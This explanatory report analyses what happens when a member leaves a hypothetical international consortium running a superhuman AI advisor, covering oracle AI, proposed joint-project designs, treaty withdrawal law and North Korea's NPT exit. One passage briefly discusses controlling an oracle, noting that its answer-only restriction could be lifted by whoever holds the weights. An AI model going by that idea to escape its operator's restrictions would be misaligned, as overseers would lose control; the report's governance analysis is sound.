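# Withdrawal, breakout and retained knowledge when a member leaves an international AI consortium

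## What a shared AI advisor is and who has proposed one

A shared AI advisor is a superhuman AI system that several states jointly own or govern. It answers questions but does not act in the world itself. The states would run it through a consortium, an international body whose members fund the advisor, govern it and ask it questions.

A state might withdraw lawfully from such a consortium, the other members might expel it, or its membership might lapse. The departing member would then lose access to the advisor but keep any useful knowledge held in its documents, its datasets or the heads of its staff. This is its retained knowledge, and the member might use it to try to build its own AI system. That possibility could change how the other members treat it while it is still in the consortium.

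No such consortium exists, but researchers have published several designs for joint AI projects between states since 2023. The idea of a machine that only answers questions predates these designs.

### An AI that only answers

Researchers call such a machine an oracle. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an Oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They worried that a system much more intelligent than people, with flawed goals, would have great power over the future. Restricting it to answering questions looked like one way to control it, but they found considerable difficulties with this approach too.

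Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and one of the three, took the idea further in *Superintelligence* (2014), which sorts advanced AI into types (summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15*). An oracle answers questions, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one, and a sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of goals that may lie far in the future. People in the field would now call genies and sovereigns agents, meaning systems that take actions such as running software, sending messages or operating machines. If a government asked an oracle how to repair a failing power grid, it would get a plan and its own engineers would decide whether to follow it, whereas an agent would start the repairs itself.

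These types differ mostly in how the system connects to the world, and much less in what is inside it. Bostrom thought that each type could more or less emulate the others, and that anyone able to make a good oracle could probably make a generally capable AI as well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, had similarly argued that a machine needs goals even to find superhuman answers, because it has to decide what to learn and how to think. If they are right, the advisor only answers questions because its operator restricts it to doing so, and a state that obtained a working copy could lift that restriction. Bostrom also noted that people can misuse an oracle that works exactly as intended, since an answer may be a blueprint that somebody else can build from.

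### The parts of the system

A present-day AI system has five main parts. The weights are the numbers learned in training that make up the model, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run it. The chips do the arithmetic, both during training and every time the model answers. The training data is the text, code and other material from which the model learns. The training methods include software, settings and a good deal of knowledge about what failed. Staff develop these methods, run the training and notice when something has gone wrong.

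Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, identify computing power, talent and data as the core inputs. They note that most of the data is already public and that the expensive part is the data experts label by hand. Methods are harder to obtain because the leading companies keep them as trade secrets and avoid patents, which would disclose them. Computing power costs the most. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the price of a leading training run would rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the price of a leading computing cluster from $3 billion to about $20.6 billion, but they warned that the method behind these figures has significant limitations.

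Some of these parts cross borders more easily than others. Weights are a computer file, so anyone with access to an unencrypted copy could in principle take it. Chips are bulky and need a lot of electricity. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, want governments to control AI development through chips because they are physical, easy to detect and already under some monitoring. Methods are partly written down and partly in people's memories.

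An ordinary member of a consortium would have no direct contact with most of this. Every member would receive answers from the advisor. The published designs also offer a member up to three other things: seats for its scientists and officials, part of the encrypted weights, and data centres on its soil. The designs differ a lot in how many of these a member gets.

### Three designs for a joint project

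MAGIC was proposed in October 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest, as an early and very strict version of the idea. The "AGI" in its name stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of the work people do. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would order cloud-computing companies to block any outside training run above a set amount of computation. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The research would take place in one isolated, heavily guarded facility in a neutral country such as Singapore, or in a looser variant, in fewer than ten coordinated laboratories. Members would mostly receive results. They would get scientific findings first, since sharing these with one more state costs almost nothing, and later a share of the economic gains from general-purpose systems.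 Hausenloy and colleagues expected states to join even without access to the internal research.

Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026) sets out a far more concrete plan, with a plain-English draft treaty attached. It models the project on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites, and calls the project "Intelsat for AGI". The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share sensitive intelligence, together with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of advanced chips. They would hire one or more existing AI companies to develop AGI and would ban large training runs outside the project. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times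 higher than MAGIC's.

The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to equity, so the United States could settle most questions alone. For a short list of major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, the plan requires two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

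Forethought proposes, as physical safeguards, putting half of the computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries, and giving the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the note, suggests doing this with Shamir's Secret Sharing, which divides a secret so that a fixed number of holders can rebuild it together and any smaller group learns nothing about it.

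With nine founders, that number would be six. A founder that left alone would take a fragment it could not use, and the remaining eight could carry on without it. If four founders left together, the remaining five could no longer unlock the stored weights, unless the project had divided them again in the meantime. The split does less to protect a copy that is in use, because the chips need the weights in a usable form to answer a question. It then matters a great deal who controls the building that houses the chips.

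Forethought meant both safeguards to stop the United States from taking full control of the data centres once AGI existed, rather than to stop a smaller member from going its own way. The newsletter edition concedes that the United States might refuse shared kill switches, and offers a milder variant in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy its own. That variant would make leaving easier, because a departing founder would already own a stock of advanced chips. Forethought describes the note as closer to work in progress than its usual publications, and the note's author has since become more hesitant about whether an international AGI project is desirable.

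The Oxford blueprint of November 2025 gives the United States no leading role. Abecassis and colleagues address what they call bridge powers, countries with real strengths in AI but without the scale to stay at the frontier alone. By their figures, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. A country that relies on American or Chinese systems risks having the supplier restrict, degrade or cut off the service. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also assumes that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own.

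The bridge powers would pool money, chips, data and researchers in a few core facilities. They would regularly share research findings and agree rules for sharing what they developed together, including industrial secrets. Abecassis and colleagues assume for illustration that members would license the finished models, but they leave the choice to the founders, who might prefer to have a central body run the models or to release them openly. That choice would largely determine what a member still had after leaving. It could keep using an openly released model, but if a central body ran the models, that body could cut off its access immediately. Under a licence, continued use would depend on the terms and on whether the member held a copy of the model.

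### If the project were only an advisor

All three are plans for general AI, and none describes a pure advisor. MAGIC's later systems would automate a large share of economic tasks. Forethought defines AGI as AI that does essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can, and the Oxford blueprint has industry, public services and defence in view. (The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, belongs to another family, since it would halt dangerous AI development and sets up no joint system to share.)

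A consortium that ran only an advisor could keep the machine in one place and send out text, so its members would need no copy of the weights and no data centres. A departing member would therefore have less hardware to take. The consortium could also record every question and refuse to answer some.

Text has the opposite weakness, because a member can easily copy an answer and nobody can take it back. Over several years a government could build up a large private archive, including answers about how to build AI, and might use it for distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. The members would also have to carry out the advice themselves, with their own engineers, laboratories and factories. Years of doing so would probably leave a state with more people who know how to do the work than if an agent had done it for them, which would leave them with the finished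 product and perhaps little understanding of it.

### What the designs provide for a member that leaves

Hausenloy and colleagues provide for scientists who leave MAGIC but make no direct provision for a state that leaves. Researchers would sign non-disclosure agreements, with prison among the penalties for breaking them, and non-compete clauses that barred them from similar AI projects afterwards. It is unclear who would enforce these against a scientist whose own government had just withdrawn. A state that withdrew would become a non-signatory, and MAGIC's members would impose export controls on chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment for non-signatories.

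Forethought's draft treaty has no withdrawal article either, so here too the rules for outsiders would largely determine what happens to a state that leaves. A non-member is in good standing if it has verifiably not tried to train models above the limit without permission and has not attacked members, by cyber means or otherwise. Under that wording, a state that left and met these conditions could still buy access to the models that the project opens to outsiders, and would receive a fraction of the profits. It would lose its influence over decisions and the member's right to buy frontier chips. The draft does not specify what would happen to the money it had invested. If the state later trained a large model of its own, it would lose its good standing, and the members would exclude it from all AI-related trade.

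The original Intelsat let any party leave on three months' notice, according to the text of its withdrawal article published by JAXA, the Japanese space agency. A departing party lost its voting rights when its notice arrived, but the body that had invested on its behalf normally still owed its share of commitments already made. The other parties could also treat a state that breached its obligations as having withdrawn. States used the article. The Republic of China, for example, gave notice on 10 September 1976 and left on 10 December, according to United Nations treaty records.

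Abecassis and colleagues propose no exit terms. They ask for rules on sharing jointly developed secrets but don't say whether a state could keep using those secrets after it left. This is understandable in a short memo meant to persuade governments to join, but the founders of a real partnership would have to settle the question before anyone shared secrets.

### What governments have agreed so far

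As of December 2026, governments have agreed on much looser forms of co-operation. In July, 29 states signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China presents as a body for co-operation and global governance (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The closest thing to a joint project is EFAI, a non-profit European laboratory that seven countries launched in Paris at the start of December. It has public computing time and €800 million in private commitments over five years (Libnanews, *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, 2026), and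 is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027 (Telecompaper, *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*).

### Four things that can matter at exit

A state leaving a consortium would have to consider answers, people, hardware and bargaining power, and the importance of each would depend on the design. Under MAGIC, it would have the results already in its files and some scientists under legal threat. Under the Oxford partnership, researchers who had worked with the shared secrets would return home, and some of the pooled chips would be in the departing member's own data centres. A founder of Intelsat for AGI might have a data centre on its territory and a fragment of the weights.

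Even before a state leaves, its bargaining power depends on whether the other members believe it could manage alone. The European governments negotiating the first Intelsat agreements considered threatening to set up a rival satellite system. They realised that European technology was not good enough and settled for the best terms they could get from the United States, as Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts.

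## The legal ways out of a treaty or consortium

States would set up a consortium by treaty, so treaty law would govern how a member could leave and what it still owed afterwards. Neither MAGIC nor Forethought's draft treaty has an exit article, so if founders adopted either unchanged, the general rules of treaty law would apply.

### Withdrawal and the other ways to stop taking part

Withdrawal is a member's lawful exit from a treaty or organisation by its own decision, usually after a notice period between announcing the exit and the exit taking legal effect. In 2002 the United States withdrew, after six months' notice, from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, its 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union to limit missile defences. The treaty had only two parties, so it ended for Russia as well. When a state leaves a treaty with many parties, the others normally continue it, as Helfer explains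 in *Terminating Treaties* (2012).

A state that suspends a treaty stops carrying it out but remains a party. In 2023, Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and accused the United States of not complying (Finke, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, 2026). The treaty had a ten-year term, which the parties extended once by five years, and it expired in February 2026 without either having to withdraw.

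In an expulsion, the other members end a state's membership against its will. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation, expelled Russia on 16 March 2022, three weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia had given notice of withdrawal the day before and would otherwise have remained a member until the end of the year, but the expulsion took effect at once. A consortium with a similar power could cut short a departing member's notice period, which would also mean losing several months of answers.

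A state can also break a treaty without leaving it. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that Moscow had violated the Biological Weapons Convention, from which no state has withdrawn. Quiet non-compliance, in which states neglect a duty and others barely object, is a milder and much more common form of breach. Finke notes that by September 2025 only 57 of the 194 parties to the Paris Agreement on climate change had submitted the emissions plans due that February.

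A secret breach could be worse for a consortium than an open exit. A member that secretly trained its own system would keep receiving answers, whereas a state that withdrew would at least lose its access.

### The default rules of the Vienna Convention

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, provides rules that apply where a treaty is silent. The United States has signed but never ratified it. Helfer says it is an open question whether the convention's exit rules bind all states as customary international law, but international officials rely on them anyway.

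Under Article 54, a state may withdraw on the terms written in the treaty, or at any time if all the parties consent. An exit that meets neither condition has no legal effect, so a state that stops co-operating is still a member and may be in breach. A state must also leave the whole treaty unless the text allows otherwise. Without such a provision, a consortium member could not renounce a ban on training its own large models and keep its right to put questions to the advisor.

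Under Article 56, a state may not withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause unless it shows that the founders meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. It must then give at least twelve months' notice.

This wording was a compromise between lawyers at the United Nations, whose disagreement Helfer describes. In 1957 Gerald Fitzmaurice proposed that a treaty with no terms for withdrawal should normally end only by agreement of all its parties. Humphrey Waldock preferred to sort treaties by type. His 1963 draft would have let states leave the founding treaties of international organisations and treaties on scientific and technical co-operation, but would have kept disarmament treaties in force indefinitely. The drafters disagreed over these lists and settled for the vaguer reference to a treaty's nature.

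A consortium like MAGIC or Forethought's project would belong on both of Waldock's lists. It would be an international organisation for technical co-operation, but its members would also promise not to do large training runs in their own laboratories, which is close to disarmament. If the founding treaty had no withdrawal clause, a government that wanted to leave would cite the co-operation as grounds for an implied right to withdraw. The other members would cite the ban to deny that right, and neither side would clearly have the stronger case.

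States have left organisations whose treaties had no exit clause. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and eight Eastern European states left the World Health Organization early in the Cold War. They all came back fairly soon, accepted that they had only been inactive members, and paid part of the dues for the years they had missed. North Korea was less successful when it tried to withdraw from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded that the covenant did not permit withdrawal. The drafters had included an exit clause in a companion protocol, so they had deliberately left one out of the covenant. The UN Secretary-General considered that withdrawal would require the consent of every other party, and Denmark stated that it did not consent. In 2000 North Korea submitted an overdue report under the covenant,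 which suggests that it had given up trying to leave.

These states either wanted to return or had little to gain by holding out. A state with a capable AI system of its own might have no such reason to accept that it was still a member. The default rule would still let the remaining members treat the state's new training runs as a breach and withhold their own performance in return, which they could not lawfully do after a valid withdrawal.

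Under Article 60, a material breach is an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. The other parties may respond by unanimously agreeing to suspend or end the treaty, either for the offender alone or for everyone, so in a consortium a single ally of the offender could block this. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender on its own. Any innocent party may also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position, and secretly training a rival to the shared advisor might well qualify. Founders who wanted to expel a member by majority vote would have to write that power into the treaty.

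Article 62 allows a state to leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the duties that remain. Finke suggests that this test could be met if an outside state gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members.

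A court would probably disagree, because governments already worry about rivals catching up and could hardly call it unforeseen. In 1997 the International Court of Justice did not let Hungary use this ground to escape a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. One of its reasons was that advances in environmental knowledge had not been completely unforeseen, and the same could be argued of advances in AI.

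Under Article 70, once a withdrawal takes effect, the state no longer has to perform the treaty, but rights, obligations and legal situations that arose from carrying it out earlier remain. The state is also still responsible for any breach it committed before that date, including during the notice period.

Under this rule a departing member would still owe its unpaid contributions, but its rights over the knowledge it retains are less clear. It could argue that it received its answers lawfully and so may keep using them. It could also argue that a promise to keep them secret, or not to train models on them, was a continuing duty that ended when it left. The founders could prevent this outcome with an express clause, since Article 70 applies only where the treaty does not provide otherwise. Many investment treaties contain such clauses, which protect existing investments for ten, fifteen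 or twenty years after the treaty ends.

### Six exit clauses compared

| Treaty | Grounds | Notice | Duties after exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | Extraordinary events that, in the state's own judgement, have jeopardised its supreme interests | Three months | No special rule; liability for earlier breaches |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | As in the NPT | 90 days | Duties under other international law, particularly the 1925 Geneva Protocol |
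| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | As in the NPT | Twelve months, and longer if the state is then in an armed conflict | No special rule; liability for earlier breaches |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | None required, but no notice in the first three years | One year | No special rule; liability for earlier breaches |
| CERN Convention, 1953 | None required | To the end of the following financial year | Debts already incurred |
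| ITER Agreement, 2006 | None required, but no notice in the first ten years and no exit for the host | To the end of the following financial year | Construction costs, and a share of decommissioning costs if the reactor is operating |

The three weapons treaties require a state to give reasons but leave it to judge them. Joyner (2012), in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, bases this reading on the words "if it decides" in Article X of the NPT. Other governments may criticise the reasons, but they cannot overrule them, and the United States conceded as much in a 2007 working paper. In Joyner's view even a defective notice does not undo the exit. Others disagree, and governments still dispute whether North Korea, the only state to have used Article X, validly left. (Article X requires three months' notice, although Finke's appendix gives six.)

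Ahlström's *Withdrawal from arms control treaties* compares North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the American exit from the ABM Treaty and concludes that the duty to explain restrained neither government. A consortium that copied the treaties' withdrawal clauses would get a written explanation and a few months' notice, but could not refuse the withdrawal.

Longer delays can have more effect. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but the agreement's waiting and notice periods delayed the exit until 4 November 2020, the day after the next presidential election. The new administration rejoined 107 days after the exit.

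### What ITER's members owe and keep

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its members are China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear energy community. Of the six arrangements in the table, it is probably the closest to an AI consortium, because its members pool money, equipment and expertise to build one very expensive machine.

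The agreement, printed in the Official Journal of the European Union (2006), came into force in October 2007, and no member could give notice until October 2017. A member that gives notice remains for another one to two years, depending on when in the financial year it does so. It still owes its full contribution to construction. If it leaves while the reactor is operating, it must also pay its agreed share of the cost of dismantling the reactor.

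Euratom, as the host, cannot withdraw. A similar rule would make sense for any state that housed the advisor's chips, because its exit could leave the other members with legal claims to a machine they could not access. But the rule would not physically stop the United States, for example, from taking control of the American half of Forethought's computing power.

The ITER agreement requires the organisation to publish its scientific results or otherwise make them widely available, after allowing a reasonable time for legal protection. It also provides for licences between members that the owner may revoke only if the licensee breaches its contractual obligations. Since withdrawal does not affect continuing rights, a departing member would apparently keep the licences it already had.

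The members may use technology from the project only for peaceful purposes. The drafters expressly extended this duty to the host state after it took over the reactor for dismantling. They relied on a general sentence preserving continuing obligations for a member that withdraws. The agreement's definition of intellectual property covers confidential know-how only if it is documented, which leaves out most of what an engineer learns by doing the work.

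States have left international scientific projects and later returned. Spain joined CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1961, left in 1969, largely because of the cost, and rejoined in 1983. CERN publishes its results, so Spanish physicists could still read them after Spain left. The United States helped to design ITER in the 1990s but had dropped out by 1999, after Congress stopped funding its part, and rejoined the negotiations in 2003. It left before the present ITER agreement existed, so the agreement's ten-year minimum did not apply. Neither state left with knowledge that threatened the other members, which may be why exit terms for scientific projects deal mainly with money.

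### How common exit clauses are

Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied a random sample of 142 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, the UN's published collection of registered treaties. According to Helfer, 60% of the sample had an exit clause. Human-rights agreements almost always had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not. The most common notice periods were twelve and six months. Most of the sampled agreements had only two parties, so the figures are at best a rough guide to what a consortium of nine or more states would choose.

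Koremenos (2016), in *(Re)discovering the continent*, argues that states fit the details of an agreement to the problem they are trying to solve. According to Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, Koremenos found that notice periods tend to be longer where each party is tempted to cheat while the others comply, and that waiting periods, during which nobody may leave, tend to be longer where a government may later be tempted to break its own promise. A consortium that banned outside training would face both temptations.

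Exit clauses are more common in organisations where a state can be outvoted. In *Insuring the weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans examined 264 international organisations founded between the mid-1940s and 2014, of which 118 had no exit clause at the start. Such clauses were present in 41% of the organisations that decided unanimously, 57% of those with majority voting and 77% of those with weighted voting. The researchers argue that a state without a veto wants some other protection against decisions that harm it, and that if it can leave easily, the stronger members have to limit how far they exploit it. They do not claim to have shown that voting rules cause exit clauses, but the pattern suggests that the smaller founders of Forethought's project would ask for one, since the United States could outvote them on most questions.

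Withdrawals are unusual but tend to cluster. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from the 5,416 multilateral agreements registered between 1945 and 2004, but they involved only 191 agreements, an average of about eight each. Clustering would be a particular problem for Forethought's project because of how the project splits the weights among its founders.

### Is four months' notice enough?

Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from an international AI agreement that would limit the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed the agreement and that some weaker states have not.

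Finke chooses a notice period of four months, based on the situation in which a member would most want to leave. In that situation, an outside state that was well behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is twelve months, but developers have completed one frontier facility in about four. A four-month notice period is shorter than most, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements from Koremenos and Nau's study.

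Four months is a maximum in this argument, because a longer notice period would hold the members back while the rival finished building. The figure also depends on the members detecting the construction on the day it starts. If they detected it a month late, the notice period would have to be three months to have the same effect. Finke acknowledges that the figure would change if construction became faster, or if the members could reliably predict or prevent a rival's expansion.

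Retained knowledge would call for a different calculation, because the danger would come from the departing member. The remaining members would need time to change compromised secrets, divide the encrypted weights again, check what the departing member still held and prepare for a rival system. If this took them fifteen months, and the departing member could build its own system six months after the training ban stopped applying to it, the notice period would have to be at least nine months. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how the two aims can conflict, since no single period can be both at least nine months and at most four.

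A drawback of a longer notice period is that it gives the departing member more time to question the consortium's joint system. All the parties' obligations normally continue until the exit takes effect, so the consortium would have to keep answering the member's questions for three times as long under twelve months' notice as under four. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also has a twelve-month notice period, but it avoids this problem because it sets up no joint system.

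A consortium could avoid much of the problem by ending a departing member's access before its duties, as the original Intelsat agreement did with voting rights. The member could lose access to the advisor's most sensitive answers on the day it gave notice, while inspections and the ban on large training runs continued for a year or more. Even this would be too late if a government had asked its most useful questions before giving notice.

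A long waiting period before withdrawal could make matters worse. ITER's ten-year minimum protects the other members while construction costs are high, but a state that used an AI advisor for ten years would have all the answers it received in that time when it left.

Finke's concern about an outside rival would also matter less in a consortium. The members would already have a joint system, and they could respond to the rival's data centre by agreeing to train a stronger system together. Finke would not recommend a withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

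## North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and it tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The case is weaker evidence than it appears that a state might join an AI consortium, learn what it can, leave and then build its own system. North Korea certainly kept its nuclear knowledge when it left, but the case is much weaker than it looks for the claims that the treaty gave it that knowledge and that leaving made the weapon possible.

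Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They also accept safeguards, inspections and measurements by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The dispute with North Korea was mainly about plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel. A reprocessing plant can separate it from the used fuel.

### From accession to the first test

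North Korea joined the treaty on 12 December 1985. It wanted power reactors from the Soviet Union, which reportedly made joining a condition of supplying them, according to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997). The Soviet Union never delivered the reactors. New members had eighteen months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but North Korea's took effect only on 10 April 1992, nearly five years late. In the meantime, it insisted that any inspections be matched by inspections of American bases in South Korea.

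North Korea had declared that it separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990, but after six inspections between May 1992 and February 1993, the IAEA concluded that it had separated plutonium on three occasions between 1989 and 1991. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Peh and Park, 2026) reports that IAEA officials estimated the total at 7 to 14 kilograms. The agency asked to visit two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, and North Korea refused. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection, a power it had not used before, and North Korea refused again.

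On 12 March 1993, North Korea gave three months' notice that it would leave the treaty. It cited Team Spirit, a joint American and South Korean military exercise, and the alleged bias of the inspectors. The IAEA's board found it in non-compliance on 1 April, and on 11 May the UN Security Council called on it to comply. Peh and Park think North Korea meant to create a crisis that would bring the United States into direct talks. The talks took place, and in June North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

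In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon, its main nuclear centre, in a way that kept inspectors from reconstructing the reactor's history. In June it left the IAEA, although the agency held that North Korea's safeguards duties still applied. The United States considered air strikes on Yongbyon. Former President Jimmy Carter defused the crisis by visiting North Korea that month, and the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994.

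According to NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear threats, North Korea promised to freeze and eventually dismantle its reactors and reprocessing plant, let the IAEA monitor the freeze, and remain a party to the NPT. The United States promised to arrange for fuel oil and new power reactors of a different type. The freeze lasted eight years, during which North Korea produced no plutonium, according to the International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT*. The reactor project fell badly behind schedule. The first reactor was due in 2003, but builders did not pour its first concrete until August 2002.

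In October 2002, American officials announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, which is another route to a weapon. North Korea later denied having made the admission. The international body that supplied the fuel oil suspended deliveries from December. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, North Korea announced the end of the freeze on 12 December, citing the lost oil. It began to cut the agency's seals and disable its cameras on 22 December, and it ordered the inspectors out on 27 December.

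On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993, so one more day was enough. It also told the other parties that it had no intention of making nuclear weapons. It restarted the Yongbyon reactor the same month, said in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons, and first tested one on 9 October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions on 14 October through Resolution 1718. *North Korea not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty, UN envoy says* (Blackburn, 2026) reports that North Korea's UN envoy still maintained in May 2026 that the treaty did not bind the country.

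### Was the exit valid?

Lawyers disagree about whether North Korea gave proper notice, whether its reasons were good enough, and whether anyone else has the power to judge them.

Two weeks after North Korea announced its withdrawal, Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, accepted that it had not given the required three months' notice. But Kirgis reads the notice rule as a promise, not a condition of leaving, so breaking it does not necessarily invalidate the exit. One could argue that the exit took effect three months after the announcement. If it took effect at once, any state that could show harm from the short notice would in theory have a claim to reparation. *International Law and North Korean Nuclear Testing*, a later commentary from the American Society of International Law, follows the same reasoning. Du Preez and Potter (2003), in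 *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*, describe 10 April 2003, three months after the announcement, as the generally accepted date of withdrawal.

Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), who helped negotiate the treaty for the United States and the Soviet Union respectively, argue in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* that North Korea's withdrawal was not valid. If North Korea was reviving its 1993 notice, they argue, it had to rely on the reasons in that notice. One was a military exercise, but similar exercises had taken place many times, and the United States had withdrawn its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. The other was a complaint about inspectors. In their view, neither was the kind of extraordinary event the treaty requires, one related to the spread of nuclear weapons. In 2003 North Korea also complained that President George W. Bush had included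 it in an "axis of evil" and was planning a pre-emptive attack. To rely on those reasons, it would have needed to give a new notice and wait the full three months.

Bunn and Timerbaev concede that the three-month notice period has long since passed, so their argument now depends mainly on the reasons North Korea gave. They support it with the drafting history of the withdrawal clause. The drafters took most of the wording from the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, but they added a duty to send the notice and the reasons to the Security Council. Brazil objected that the Council should have no part in how states leave treaties. The American and Soviet delegates replied that a withdrawal could affect international peace, for which the Council is responsible. Bunn and Timerbaev infer that the Council may judge a state's reasons and may delay or prevent its exit.

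This history shows that the drafters wanted the Security Council to be able to respond to a withdrawal, but not that weak reasons make a withdrawal void. The Council's power to act against threats to peace comes from the UN Charter and applies to all states, including those outside the NPT. Kirgis similarly argues that the treaty has no procedure for testing a state's good faith, but that the Council could treat even a lawful exit as a threat to peace. Joyner also considers North Korea to be outside the treaty, with the same legal status as India, Pakistan and Israel.

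Governments have not been consistent either. At the NPT's review conference in May 2005, the United States called withdrawal a sovereign right. At the G8 summit that July, it joined the other governments in calling on North Korea to return to full compliance with the treaty. Bunn and Timerbaev read this as implying that North Korea was still a member.

### Why the question stayed open

No institution had both the authority and the wish to decide whether North Korea had left the treaty. The NPT has no secretariat or executive board. Its depositaries, the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia, keep its official records, but they issued no agreed statement. The IAEA says it cannot determine who belongs to the treaty because it is not a party. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance*, there is still no definitive legal opinion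 on the question.

At the 2005 conference, the chair held North Korea's nameplate aside to avoid taking a position on whether the country was still a party to the treaty. Ford, a former American non-proliferation official, explains in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* that displaying the nameplate would have signalled that North Korea was still a party, while discarding it would have accepted that the withdrawal was effective. Ford calls the practice a charade.

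The International Peace Institute gives practical reasons for not recognising North Korea's withdrawal. If North Korea came back, other states might have no official withdrawal to cite as a precedent. If the other parties accepted the exit and did nothing, they would suggest that a state may prepare a weapons programme inside the treaty and then leave. To punish the exit, they would need a legal basis for penalising a state that had exercised a treaty right. Recognition would also have created an awkward new category, a former member that had promised not to build nuclear weapons and now had them.

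The ambiguity over North Korea's withdrawal allowed it to offer its return to the treaty as a concession. In September 2005, in talks with China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, it agreed to give up its nuclear weapons and rejoin the treaty in exchange for economic aid and security guarantees. The governments soon disagreed about the terms, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon thirteen months after the agreement.

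The Security Council discussed the case behind closed doors on 9 April 2003, the day before the withdrawal would take effect if North Korea had to give a full three months' notice. Its president then told reporters that members had expressed concern and would follow developments. China had held up a statement critical of North Korea on 8 April, arguing that it would complicate diplomacy, and Russia also opposed the Council's involvement.

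Du Preez and Potter identify several other obstacles to Council action. The Council was already divided over the war in Iraq. Pakistan, which had never joined the NPT, held a seat on the Council, and some reports linked it to North Korea's enrichment programme. North Korea had warned that it would regard sanctions as a declaration of war. The United States had helped put the subject on the agenda but did not press for action.

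Bunn and Rhinelander write in *NPT Withdrawal* that China had also opposed firm action in 1993, when most other Security Council members seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty. China wanted negotiations instead, and it hosted them from April 2003. Ford is more critical of China and Russia, arguing that both tolerated the spread of nuclear weapons when it mainly threatened the United States and its allies. Whichever explanation is right, a single permanent member could veto any response.

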